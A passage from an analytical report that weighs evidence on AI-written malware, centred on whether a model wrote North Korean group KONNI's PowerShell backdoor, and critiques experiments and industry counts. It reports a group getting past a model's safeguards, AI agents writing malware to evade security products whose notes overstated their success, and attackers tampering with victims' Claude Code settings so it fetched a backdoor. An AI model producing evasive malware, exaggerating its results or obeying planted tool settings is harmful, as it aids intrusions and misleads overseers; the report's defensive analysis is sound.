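These figures are easy to overinterpret. The researchers drew the test cases from 15% of the full scripts and 10% of the one-line commands, so nearly half were single commands. A single command may trigger only one or two rules, which makes a complete match easier than for a long backdoor. The researchers didn't report separate overlap figures for full scripts. Two scripts can also trigger the same rules without working equally well, since a rule may respond to an action that achieves nothing.

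The models also worked from detailed descriptions, which set out each script's operations step by step and averaged 105 tokens, against 396 for the code. People had written these descriptions from finished malware, so the designs already worked. An attacker starting with a vague idea would have to work out the design first, or get a model to do it. The researchers had also switched off the computers' security software and supplied artificial replies to network requests, so the experiment can't show whether security software would have stopped the scripts or whether they could have kept in contact with a real command server.

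Small models are a conservative test of what was possible by late 2025, because a group with access to a leading commercial model could expect better code. VoidLink's developer had already used an AI coding tool to produce much larger malware.

Pianese and colleagues checked AI-generated samples and real malware with a Microsoft tool that flags poor practice in PowerShell code. The tool found no problems in 42% to 44% of the generated samples, compared with 39% of the real malware. That difference is too small to help judge whether AI wrote a particular script. The tool also doesn't measure everything Check Point Research meant by clean structure. The models were trained on real malware, so a general-purpose chatbot might write tidier code.

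### How much AI-written malware varies

Antivirus programs often look for signatures, fixed pieces of code that known malware contains. If attackers had a model write a new version for every victim, a signature taken from one version might miss the rest. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026), Hortea, Varlese and colleagues measured how different such versions are.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to produce 200 versions of a file-stealing program in the scripting language Lua. Each version had one part to find the files, one to encrypt them, one to send them out and one to connect the other three. The researchers asked only for working code for half of the versions, and for the other half they also asked the model to avoid its earlier designs. They tested every part and kept only versions that worked.

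The researchers measured the distance between two programs by counting the changes needed to turn one program's structure into the other's, then dividing by the size of the larger program, so 0 means the structures are identical. When they didn't ask for variety, the three working parts had average distances between 0.24 and 0.38, but the connecting part was almost the same each time, with an average of 0.085. When they asked for variety, the connecting part's average rose to 0.38.

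The researchers then tried to sort the versions into families, as analysts do with related malware. When they asked for variety, between 88% and 93% of the versions of three parts didn't fit into any family, compared with only 2% for the part that sent out the files.

Signatures did much better. For two of the four parts, a single short sequence of code appeared in all 100 versions, whether or not the researchers had asked for variety. For the other two, at most three signatures covered every version. The model had changed how each part worked internally but kept the names and instructions that the parts used to call each other.

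This result partly reflects the experiment's design. The researchers specified how the parts should connect, and the model had to follow those instructions for the program to work. They warn that malware written as a single piece might lack such fixed features. They also reduced the risk of false alarms by ignoring sequences containing only standard Lua terms, but that is a weaker safeguard than testing the signatures on harmless programs.

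The researchers estimated that a working version cost $0.41, or $0.73 when they asked for variety. At those prices, attackers can afford a new file for every victim, and a defender who blocks only exact copies of known files will miss most of them. Signatures based on something the attackers need to keep the same can still work, as can rules based on behaviour.

The KONNI campaign's samples shared a project number, which gave defenders something of this kind. This also suggests that the attackers reused one backdoor rather than having a model write a new one for each target.

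### What the experiments add to the KONNI case

The PowerShell experiment shows that a model could have written KONNI's backdoor. If models had been unable to write such scripts, Check Point's claim would have been wrong regardless of the comments in the code. But the experiment is not evidence that a model wrote this particular script, because people can write such scripts too, and presumably wrote most of the 817 real ones that Pianese and colleagues collected.

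Fairly small models can write PowerShell malware on an attacker's own equipment, which makes it more plausible that KONNI could have used AI without leaving any record at an AI company.

The detection experiments give some support to Check Point Research's general approach. AI-written code differs from human-written code on average, and much of the difference is in the comments. But the experiments give little reason to trust a confident verdict on a single script, especially if it is in an unfamiliar language and a person may have written part of it.

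Researchers could test the approach more directly by combining PowerShell malware from before late 2022 with AI-written versions of the same programs, like those that Pianese and colleagues produced. They would need to include scripts from commercial chatbots and scripts only partly written by AI, and to keep some malware families out of the training set. They could then give analysts a mix of unlabeled scripts and measure how often a comment like KONNI's led them to the right answer.

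## Counts of AI-written malware across many samples

Experiments can show what models can write, but not how often attackers use them. Two security companies studied large collections of real files to find out, and their results seem to conflict. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, reported for Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 that only 12 of 405 AI-linked samples had turned up on customers' computers, and that the company's products had raised an alert for every one. Arctic Wolf collected 22,331 files with apparent traces of AI, and signature-based antivirus programs had missed 39% of them at the time.

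### How each company chose its files

McBroom's samples came from VirusTotal, from Palo Alto Networks' own file-analysis service and from published research. A file qualified if AI played a part in how it worked or how it reached victims, or if it only used AI branding. For example, a cryptocurrency miner, which uses a victim's computer to earn digital money, counted if its file name included "ChatGPT".

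Unit 42 then searched its customers' records for those files. Records from individual computers, covering December 2024 to June 2025, contained 12 of the samples, or 3%. Separate records of files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent in for analysis contained about 15 to 20.

McBroom sorted the other 97% into researchers' demonstrations, files that companies use to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with an AI name. Some of the evidence for this is strong. Some of the ransomware, for example, demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could ever collect the money. McBroom also took detailed debugging messages as a sign that nobody meant to use a program in a real attack. This evidence is weaker, because Slopoly had detailed logging and ransomware attackers relied on it for more than a week.

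Arctic Wolf wrote rules in YARA, a tool that searches the contents of files for chosen patterns, and applied them to several malware collections between February 2025 and February 2026. An emoji in a script could be enough for a match, but a conventional program that only borrowed ChatGPT's name would probably not have matched.

| | McBroom | Arctic Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 405 | 22,331 |
| Reason for including a file | Any link to AI, even in name only | A match with a rule for traces of AI |
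| Where the company looked | Its own customers' records | Several malware collections |
| Period | Computer records from December 2024 to June 2025 | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Test of detection | Alerts on customers' computers | Signature-based antivirus results at the time of collection |
| Result | Alerts for all 12 files found there | 39% missed |

Unit 42 counted the known samples that reached its customers, and Arctic Wolf counted the files in malware collections that looked AI-written, so neither result is a share of all malware.

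### What the 12 files show

AI may not have written all 12 files. Eight were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe was partly written by AI. McBroom's text gives seven FunkSec variants, but the accompanying list has eight, which is the number needed to reach the total of 12.

The other four were a fake recipe app, a backdoor posing as a Dropbox installer, a password stealer and a file posing as part of a Chinese antivirus product. McBroom included the last because it had arrived alongside AI-themed lures. About the backdoor, McBroom wrote only that attackers use AI to produce delivery programs like it. Of the five families, therefore, only FunkSec has specific support for the claim that AI wrote some of its code, and it accounts for 2% of the collection.

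A count of files is also a poor measure of the number of attacks. The recipe app was one file, but it reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts.

Unit 42's search could easily have missed AI-written malware. It looked for 405 files by their digital fingerprints, so a slightly different version of the same program would not have matched. Hortea and colleagues produced new working versions of a program for less than a dollar each. If attackers did that for every victim, the copy on VirusTotal would not match any other victim's copy. Unit 42 also saw only Palo Alto Networks' customers, which probably excludes many freelance developers and small blockchain companies.

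A bigger problem for the KONNI case is that the records from customers' computers end in June 2025, four months before anyone uploaded the earliest known samples from the blockchain campaign. So although the study appeared in August 2026, it can't cover that campaign or anything later. McBroom also gave no dates for most of the 405 samples. Any that first appeared after June 2025 could not have shown up in the records and would have counted towards the 97%.

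Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, drew a conclusion about success from these numbers, but that requires a comparison with ordinary malware, which Unit 42 did not make. Most files on VirusTotal probably never reach any one company's customers. The figure for conventional samples could also be about 3%, which would mean AI makes no difference to how far malware spreads, but it could just as well be 1% or 10%.

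### What Arctic Wolf's rules could find and miss

A rule for detecting emojis in batch files and other scripts produced 30% of Arctic Wolf's matches, a broader emoji rule produced 9%, and a rule for batch files with more comments than code produced 5%. Analysts cite stylistic signs like these when they call a script AI-written, as Check Point Research did with KONNI's backdoor.

Arctic Wolf lists emojis, tutorial-style comments and numbered steps as typical of AI-assisted malware, but it chose the files because they had such features, so this part of its argument is circular. The collection can't show how often AI-written malware has these features, or how often human-written malware does.

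Some of the other rules could match harmless programs. About 8% of the samples had code for connecting to an AI service while running, and about 7% contained a stored access key for such a service. An amateur programmer's chatbot might have both. Malware collections often contain harmless files that people uploaded out of caution, and Arctic Wolf did not explain how it confirmed that each of its 22,331 files was malicious.

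Its researchers read 92 files by hand, about 0.4% of the total. They chose these files to cover different programming languages and unusual behaviour, not at random, so they couldn't use them to estimate how many of the matches were mistakes. More than half of the files in a manually reviewed group had names beginning with "deepseek_", after the Chinese company's models, but that group may not resemble the rest of the collection.

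A few of the traces are much better evidence. Some scripts contained numbered citation markers, which DeepSeek's chatbot adds when it searches the web. A person has no reason to type these markers into a program, so whoever made the script almost certainly pasted in the chatbot's answer. But Arctic Wolf did not report how many files had them.

The rules could also miss AI-written malware, especially if the attackers obfuscated it. Someone uploaded the first known samples from KONNI's campaign during the period Arctic Wolf studied, but a rule that searches for comments would not find the comments in the January backdoor while the script was still encoded. The only PowerShell rule in the published list looked for code in the style of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, and produced 1% of the matches.

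Other companies have the same difficulty. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's involvement as often "invisible in the finished artifact". *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the British security company Sophos, concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove, which is plausible but doesn't provide a number. Arctic Wolf's total could be too high because of emojis unrelated to AI or too low because of hidden AI use, and nobody has measured either error.

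### Whether the number is growing

Arctic Wolf says AI-assisted malware has moved from isolated experiments to routine use. Its monthly counts did not grow steadily. They rose from 155 files in February 2025 to 1,441 in March and peaked at 2,454 in August, then fell to 1,321 in February 2026. Arctic Wolf counted 11,204 files from March to August and 10,547 in the following six months. These counts leave out about 400 files because of missing data.

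The company links the early jump to DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out on 20 January 2025. But its counts begin in February, so they include no month before the release. The February figure may also be low for another reason, such as a late start to the search. Several years of counts using the same rules would be better evidence, especially if they began before ChatGPT came out.

Even then, a rising count would have to be compared with the total number of files. If people uploaded twice as many scripts of every kind, matches would double without any change in how attackers worked. A stable count could also hide growth in AI-written malware if attackers learned to remove the emojis and comments.

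### Why one study reports missed files and the other reports none

The two detection results are compatible because they come from different tests. A new script can easily get past signatures, but behavioural detection looks for suspicious actions, such as a hidden program changing the antivirus settings, and these may be the same however the code is written. In the laboratory, Pianese and colleagues found that generated PowerShell scripts often differed in wording from real malware but did the same things.

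SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) makes the same distinction about the script that Huntress recovered. Signatures were of little use against a one-off script, but a defender could have noticed any of the other steps in the intrusion, which were familiar. The attacker logged in remotely with stolen credentials, put tools in a commonly used Windows folder and took data out through legitimate cloud services.

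Arctic Wolf's 39% does not show that AI-written malware is harder to detect than other malware. New malware often has few detections when first uploaded, whether or not AI wrote it, and antivirus companies add signatures later. Arctic Wolf gave no comparison figure for ordinary scripts of the same age. It interpreted the missed files as a sign of evasion or new construction, but some may have been missed because they were harmless.

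Unit 42's perfect score is limited evidence of how well the product detects such malware. All 405 samples came from sources where someone had already noticed them, so the collection excluded malware that nobody had noticed. Twelve files is also a very small sample. A product that missed one such file in five would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time. Eight of the 12 came from one family, so the set is closer to five separate tests than 12, and the same product would pass all five about a third of the time.

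Arctic Wolf also ran some of its samples in a laboratory. Its endpoint product blocked "the majority" before they started, and its other tools raised alerts about the behaviour of samples that ran. The company did not publish exact rates. Both firms sell the kind of product they tested, but their main conclusion, that AI-written malware still has to do things defenders can see, is reasonable.

McBroom goes further, writing that the AI component "does not evade detection" and changes only how people write the code. That may have been true of the samples from early 2025, but attackers can also use AI to test whether malware will get past a particular product. In May 2026, Sophos found an intruder doing this on a device in a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents wrote malware and tested it against commercial security products, producing nearly 80 components to try more than 70 evasion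 techniques.

The agents reported almost complete success in their notes, but Sophos' analysts thought the evidence did not fully support this. The same operator later stole data and deployed ransomware. Sophos could describe the agents' work only because the intruder had left the development system where investigators could examine it. If they had recovered only the finished programs, a search for emojis or explanatory comments might have found nothing.

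### The claim that AI assists half of all malware

The survey *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Ahi and Valizadeh, 2025) gives a far higher estimate than either company's data could support. According to its table, the share of malware that was "LLM-assisted" rose from 2% in 2021 to 5% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 30% in 2024, with a projected 50% in 2025. Its summary calls this malware "LLM-generated", which is a much stronger claim.

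The survey credits the figures to an almanac that the research company Cybersecurity Ventures published in January 2024. That was too early to include counts for 2024 or 2025, so at least two of the five percentages must be forecasts, but the survey labels only the last as a projection.

The almanac doesn't appear to contain the other three either. *2024 Cybersecurity Almanac* (Morgan, 2024), dated June 2024, lists statistics on cybercrime, spending and AI, but no annual series on AI-written malware. The closest item is IBM's statement that its researchers had not yet seen any campaigns engineered with AI.

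The numbers would be doubtful even with a better source. The table implies nearly 1.7 million detections of AI-assisted malware in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when few people had access to a model that could write useful code. The survey calculates such totals by multiplying all malware detections by round percentages, so the precise-looking totals are no more reliable than those percentages. It also describes no method for identifying files a model had helped write.

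Another large figure had a similar problem. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that the MIT Sloan School of Management withdrew a working paper that had linked about 81% of recorded ransomware attacks to AI. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, critics could not tell how the researchers had established that AI was involved, and some of the malware in the paper had been inactive for years.

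### Surveys of victims and counts of accounts

More recent figures come from surveys of ransomware victims and don't estimate the number of AI-written files. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported a survey in which 84% of victims said that criminals had used AI in the attack. In a July survey covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, 65% thought AI had made the attack more effective, for example through more convincing phishing emails. Victims may be able to judge an email, but they seldom know who or what wrote the malware.

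Counts of malware files also cover only part of what attackers do. Çıtak (2026) reports that 82% of the activity the security company CrowdStrike detected involved no malware, because intruders often log in with stolen passwords and use programs already on the computer. CrowdStrike also counted 89% more AI-enabled operations than a year earlier, but better phishing or faster research could explain that increase even if the number of AI-written backdoors did not grow.

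An AI company can count malicious users instead of malware files. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their users had sought help at every stage of an attack, from researching targets to causing damage. Anthropic could see their requests, which are much better evidence of AI use than code style. However, it included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and it could see only people using its own models.

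No count of files appears to cover the second half of 2026. Unit 42 published its study after Arctic Wolf did, but Arctic Wolf's data are more recent.

### What a reliable estimate would require

Neither company's study provides a base rate of AI-generated scripts against which to judge KONNI's placeholder comment. To estimate one, researchers could take a random sample of malicious PowerShell scripts from one period, apply a detector and correct for the detector's errors. If they knew its detection and false-alarm rates for this kind of code, they could calculate:

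AI-written share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the detector flagged 3% of the scripts. If it detected 80% of AI-written scripts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 2.5% of the scripts would be AI-written. If it detected only 15% of AI-written scripts, with the same false-alarm rate, the estimate would rise to about 14%. If the false-alarm rate were 3%, false alarms alone would account for the flagged scripts, and the estimate would be zero.

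Arctic Wolf could not make this correction because it did not know how often its rules were wrong. It also did not report how many files it had searched. Until somebody does this work, neither study can justify a base rate of 5%, 20% or 50% for scripts like KONNI's.

### Speed, skill and KONNI's place among the samples

The evidence that AI speeds up malware development is better in individual cases than in the large collections. McBroom took seven FunkSec builds in six days as a sign of AI assistance, but a programmer working by hand may compile a program several times in an afternoon. The dated VoidLink records are more convincing, although Check Point Research took its figure for the normal development time from a plan that a model had apparently written. Sophos estimated that the agents it found had cut testing from weeks to days.

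Arctic Wolf's collection offers some support for the idea that AI helps people with little skill. Some of its samples could never have worked. Several tried to load Mimikatz, a Windows program for stealing passwords, as if it were a component of Python, and stopped immediately. Other samples were usable, and Arctic Wolf thinks novices progressed from broken code to working code by repeatedly asking a model for corrections. But it did not follow individual authors over time or show what they could have written without AI. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* similarly describes most attackers as being at an early stage and using AI mainly to help with coding.

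About 1.4% of Arctic Wolf's files, roughly 310, had links to known espionage or criminal groups. The company attributed most of the rest to unknown or less skilled authors, but an unknown author may be very capable. The search was also more likely to find careless authors, because those who remove comments and obfuscate their code leave less for the rules to match. The real share from established groups could therefore be higher.

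If Check Point Research is right that KONNI was behind the backdoor and that AI wrote it, the backdoor belongs in this small minority. The group had been using its own malware since at least 2014, so it could already carry out attacks without an AI model. It also used targeted project documents, whereas Unit 42's 12 files showed no concentration in any industry or region.

Arctic Wolf thinks established groups mostly add AI to their existing methods, using it to fix errors and produce new variants faster, but it did not measure how much time they save. The January files fit that description, with a possibly AI-written script inside a familiar chain of shortcuts and batch files. The rest of the chain produced warning signs familiar to defenders, including suspicious PowerShell activity and new scheduled tasks. Both were among the behaviours that set off alerts in Arctic Wolf's tests.

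## Other observations of North Korean groups using AI

Counts of malware files don't show how often scripts like KONNI's are AI-generated, but the habits of other North Korean groups may help in judging how likely it is. If those groups routinely use models to write malware, it would be unsurprising for KONNI to do the same. If they mostly use AI for emails and fake CVs, the evidence for Check Point's claim has to come almost entirely from the script.

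Observers can report different things depending on the evidence they have. AI companies can see what people type into their models, investigators sometimes find the attackers' own tools and servers, and victims' systems can hold traces of what the attackers did after breaking in.

### What AI companies have reported

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have reported cases of North Korean use of AI, but none appears to have named KONNI, which Microsoft calls Opal Sleet, in those cases. An AI company can connect a request with the code its model wrote in reply, which nobody has been able to do for KONNI's backdoor.

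The case most similar to Check Point's is that of Coral Sleet, a North Korean group that often approaches people with fake job interviews or financial offers. According to Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026), the group used AI coding tools to write, refine and rewrite parts of its malware. It also got around a model's safeguards to produce new malicious programs, and used AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to create fake company websites and set up servers.

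Microsoft published extracts from OtterCookie, one of Coral Sleet's programs. They contain green ticks for successful requests, red crosses for errors, and the comment "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed". Like the placeholder comment in KONNI's backdoor, this comment sounds addressed to whoever asked for the code. But programmers also write "for now" in notes to themselves, and these extracts are the same kind of evidence that Check Point had.

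Check Point Research and Microsoft don't entirely agree on what AI-written code looks like. Check Point pointed to a tidy structure, while Microsoft pointed to code split into too many parts and inconsistent names for related things. An analyst who accepted both descriptions could find signs of AI in both neat and messy code.

The malware development Microsoft described is closer to "AI-assisted" than to "AI-generated". Microsoft concluded that people still direct the writing of malware and use AI to fix errors, adapt code to new settings or rewrite it in another language.

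In other cases, North Korean groups used AI for research. Microsoft, working with OpenAI, saw Kimsuky, which it calls Emerald Sleet, use language models to study publicly reported software flaws, including one in a Windows support tool. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters and mainly targets the defence industry. The group used Google's Gemini model to look up defence and cybersecurity companies, particular technical jobs and their salaries. Research like this could help someone write a convincing lure, but it is not evidence of AI-written malware. The groups that Google described as using Gemini to develop code were Chinese and Iranian.

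The most detailed cases involve the fake IT workers, whom Microsoft tracks mainly as Jasper Sleet. They asked AI models to suggest names and email formats that suited a false nationality and to pick out the required skills from job advertisements. They used the Faceswap app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and other software to disguise their accents in interviews. Once hired, they used AI to translate messages, reply to colleagues, answer technical questions and write pieces of code.

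Some of the requests Microsoft published, such as one for 100 Greek names, are examples of what these workers might type rather than quotations from their accounts.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a similar case involving North Korean IT workers. According to Anthropic, as cited in heise's *Threat report*, the workers often lacked the knowledge their jobs required and consulted the model constantly, both when applying and afterwards. Microsoft has suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that North Korean IT workers had created, which gives some idea of the size of the scheme but not of how many workers used AI.

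The same Anthropic report lists a North Korean malware campaign that the company disrupted automatically. The case title refers to distributing malware, which does not require using a model to write it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) also does not connect North Korea with any of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. That report covers December 2025 to August 2026, which includes the weeks around Check Point's publication. But Anthropic selected its "most notable and novel" cases, and a request for a fairly ordinary PowerShell script might not have qualified.

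An AI company can also mistake one user for another. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign using only stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. A KONNI member who used a stolen or resold account would be similarly hard to identify.

### Microsoft's ranking of North Korean groups

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (29 October 2026) is a broader assessment that placed the most active North Korean groups on a four-stage scale. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) gives the ranking as follows.

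| Stage | Groups |
|---|---|
| Operationalized (AI throughout the group's work) | Jade Sleet (TraderTraitor), Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet |
| Expanding | Emerald Sleet (Kimsuky) |
| Emerging (experiments only) | None |

Opal Sleet is not on this list. It may have been less active than the others, or Microsoft may have seen less of it. Kimsuky, the group KONNI most resembles, ranks lowest of the eight.

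Jasper Sleet, best known for using AI to get and keep jobs, is at the same stage as Coral Sleet, which used AI to develop malicious code. A high rank therefore does not mean that a group has AI write its malware.

Some of the evidence behind the ranking is indirect. Microsoft attributed more than 100 lure files from August and September 2026 to Onyx Sleet. The files' metadata, which records details of their creation, showed that the group had made dozens at a time within minutes. Microsoft thought an AI platform had very probably generated them. But an ordinary program can fill in a template just as quickly, so the timing is better evidence of automation than of AI. Variation in wording between the files would be a more useful clue.

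Microsoft also inferred that Jade Sleet had used AI, because the group set up convincing recruitment campaigns for three fake companies so quickly in June. IntelFusions reports that Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet have started using an AI hacking agent called ARTEX. Microsoft still judged that people directed all these groups' operations.

### Signs of AI in Kimsuky's code

In August 2026 Enki White Hat reported signs of AI use in the code of a Chrome extension that Kimsuky used to steal data from Gmail accounts. The code was full of detailed Korean comments, emojis and debug messages. The rest of the attack looked much like KONNI's, with a malicious shortcut, a scheduled task and PowerShell scripts from a command server.

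*Kimsuky APT43 analysis of the new PebbleDash AppleSeed toolset* mentions emojis in the debug messages of another Kimsuky program, HelloDoor. The backdoor was at an early stage of development and was the group's first in Rust. A programmer working in an unfamiliar language has an obvious reason to ask a model for help, which makes AI use a more believable explanation for the emojis.

Neither case confirms that Check Point Research interpreted the signs correctly, because the analysts who examined Kimsuky's code also judged it by its style. If security companies overestimate how often emojis and long comments come from a model, several of them could make the same mistake independently.

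### Kimsuky's own AI tools

The best evidence about Kimsuky comes from its command servers. Genians spent months studying their logs, and in August 2026 it published an analysis of a series of attacks that it calls Operation GitPower and attributes to the group. The attackers also used the servers to develop and test malware, manage stolen data and learn about AI.

The logs contained traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running language models on one's own computer. The traces included the pair of key files that Ollama creates the first time it runs, so someone had started it at least once. GPT4All had a database that allows a model to search the user's documents before answering. Genians warned that the group could use this to find valuable information in stolen files, but did not report which documents the database covered.

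The operators had also collected speech recognition tools, software components for building AI into their own programs, and Korean-language tutorials on all of this. Genians found no sign that the operators had trained a model and concluded that they were still learning how to use existing models in their attacks.

The maker of a local model has no record of what people ask it and no account to ban, because users download the model as a set of files and run it on their own computers, even without an internet connection. Requests to an online chatbot go to the provider's computers, where the company can store them, check them for misuse and link them to an account.

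The blogger cyberwarrior76 points out in *THE OFFLINE TURN* that such use can't appear in an AI company's threat report either. In Kimsuky's case, the evidence survived only in the operators' own logs.

Kimsuky's operators also used the online services ChatGPT and Cursor, an AI coding tool. Genians reconstructed one request from recorded keystrokes. An operator typed a question in Korean about turning off a feature of Microsoft Defender, translated it with Google Translate and pasted the English version into ChatGPT. In another text, the operator asked for a careful search of some data for passwords and cryptocurrency wallet details, but the researchers could not confirm that this text reached an AI service.

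The translated question may help explain why the comments in KONNI's backdoor were in English. Models usually answer in the language of the request, so someone who translated requests into English, as the Kimsuky operator did, would receive code with English comments. Check Point Research also found users of criminal forums recommending English, but to get better answers from local models. The Korean comments in Kimsuky's Chrome extension, however, suggest that not everyone in that group wrote requests in English.

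The logs also link AI tools to cryptocurrency lures. An operator used Cursor to edit a requirements document for a project named after Pump.fun, a site for creating and trading cryptocurrencies, and then checked the resulting PDF. KONNI's lures were also blockchain project documents. The group may have used AI to help write them, but Check Point Research reported no sign of that.

Genians believes that Kimsuky has regularly used AI-written documents as lures since the start of 2026. Two of them listed a programming library as their author and were created at 5:00:04 one morning and 5:00:44 another morning about two weeks later. A program evidently produced these files on a schedule, but that doesn't show whether AI wrote the text. The emojis in the lures' headings and their uniform page design are slightly better evidence of AI. The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake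 to target S. Korean institutions* (2025) reports that Kimsuky had earlier used AI-generated images in attacks on South Korean institutions, including a July 2025 phishing attempt against a military-related organisation.

The analysis does not match any request to an AI model with a piece of malware. In the closest example, an operator used Cursor to look at test results from a script that collects information about infected computers. But Cursor can also be used as an ordinary text editor, so opening a file in it does not mean that a model wrote the script.

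### How useful a local model would have been

Local models had practical drawbacks when KONNI was preparing its files. Check Point Research studied discussions on criminal forums in January and February 2026 and found plenty of interest in local models but little success with them. Users estimated that a good system would cost between $5,000 and $50,000 and take three to twelve months to train. A seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". In tests by the developers of RAPTOR, a security research tool, commercial models consistently wrote programs to exploit software flaws that at least compiled, for about three cents per flaw, while the output of local models was "often broken".

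A PowerShell backdoor is usually much easier to write than a program that exploits a flaw, but Pianese and colleagues still had to train their small models further before the models wrote PowerShell malware accurately enough. A group without that expertise would probably have found a commercial chatbot easier to use, despite the risk of leaving a record with the provider.

### Attacks through victims' coding assistants

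In November 2026 Google described a different use of AI against the cryptocurrency industry. Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, reports that a suspected North Korean cluster, which Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, had broken into several cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) gives UNC1069 and MASAN as other names for the cluster.

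The attackers used AI to help deceive people at these organisations and gain access. They then reached internal code repositories and changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so that it downloaded a backdoor. Development teams often share these settings along with their code, so one change could affect several people.

In this case, the attackers used the victim's own AI tool to deliver malware. A human could have written the entire backdoor, and the published summaries of Google's findings don't suggest that a model did. Reddy correctly says that the attackers abused a coding assistant "to spread malware", but a reader could easily mistake the case for further evidence of AI-written malware.

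Other malware queries an AI model while it runs. Google (2025) described what it considered the first families of this kind, which can obtain new code from the model during an attack. Check Point Research reported no such behavior in KONNI's backdoor, which received its instructions from an ordinary command server.

EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) reports that Google also found an exposed server with an AI system set up to look for software flaws and test ways to exploit them. The article treats this as a separate discovery, so it should not count as evidence about North Korea.

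MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE shows that at least one suspected North Korean cluster understood developers' AI tools well enough to use them against their owners. It targeted the same kind of victim as KONNI's lures, but nobody has publicly linked the two.

### How far the evidence applies to KONNI

These cases don't show what proportion of North Korean malware involves AI. Companies publish the examples they find interesting, and they would rarely report that a group had written its scripts without AI. They also have commercial interests. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell both AI and protection against it.

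Selection bias could also hide AI use. Check Point Research notes that most of what outsiders can observe comes from public forums, where users tend to be less skilled and more capable attackers leave far fewer traces. KONNI's absence from such forums is therefore poor evidence that it avoids AI, though it isn't evidence of AI use either, because a group that never used a model would also be absent.

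North Korean groups also differ in how much they depend on AI. cyberwarrior76 cites findings by the security company Expel on HexagonalRodent, a North Korean cluster whose operators could not write code without AI but took about $12 million in three months. KONNI already had its own malware and did not depend on AI in this way. It is unsettled whether KONNI is a branch of Kimsuky, and even if it is, its members may use different tools from the operators whose logs Genians studied.

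The dates are also a problem. KONNI's backdoor was probably complete by early January 2026. The Kimsuky lures that Genians dated came from March, Enki White Hat studied attacks from the first half of the year, and the Onyx Sleet files were from August and September. Models improved quickly over those months, and groups that used them heavily by the autumn may have used them little a year earlier. The cases that clearly date from 2025 or earlier mostly involve research, images and job fraud.

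A calculation with assumed numbers shows how little it helps to know that most North Korean groups use AI for something. Suppose there was an 80% chance that KONNI used AI at all in late 2025, and a 50% chance that, if so, it used AI to write malware. Suppose also that a group doing this would have a model write most of the text in 30% of its scripts. Before anyone read a particular KONNI script, the chance that it was AI-generated would be:

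0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12%

If a comment like the one in KONNI's backdoor is five times as common in AI-generated scripts as in others, finding it raises the chance that AI generated the backdoor from 12% to 41%. If it is 25 times as common, the chance rises to 77%. Being certain that KONNI used AI for something would raise the starting figure only from 12% to 15%. Knowing how often such groups have models write their scripts would be much more useful, but none of the companies has published that.

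Nobody appears to have reported signs of AI in later KONNI operations. The known one, VelvetCake, also relied on PowerShell scripts. If researchers recover more of those scripts, they could look for explanatory comments like the ones in the January backdoor. Similar comments would suggest that KONNI was still producing code the same way, but wouldn't show whether it used a model. A lack of comments would be harder to interpret, since the group could have started deleting them after Check Point Research published its report.
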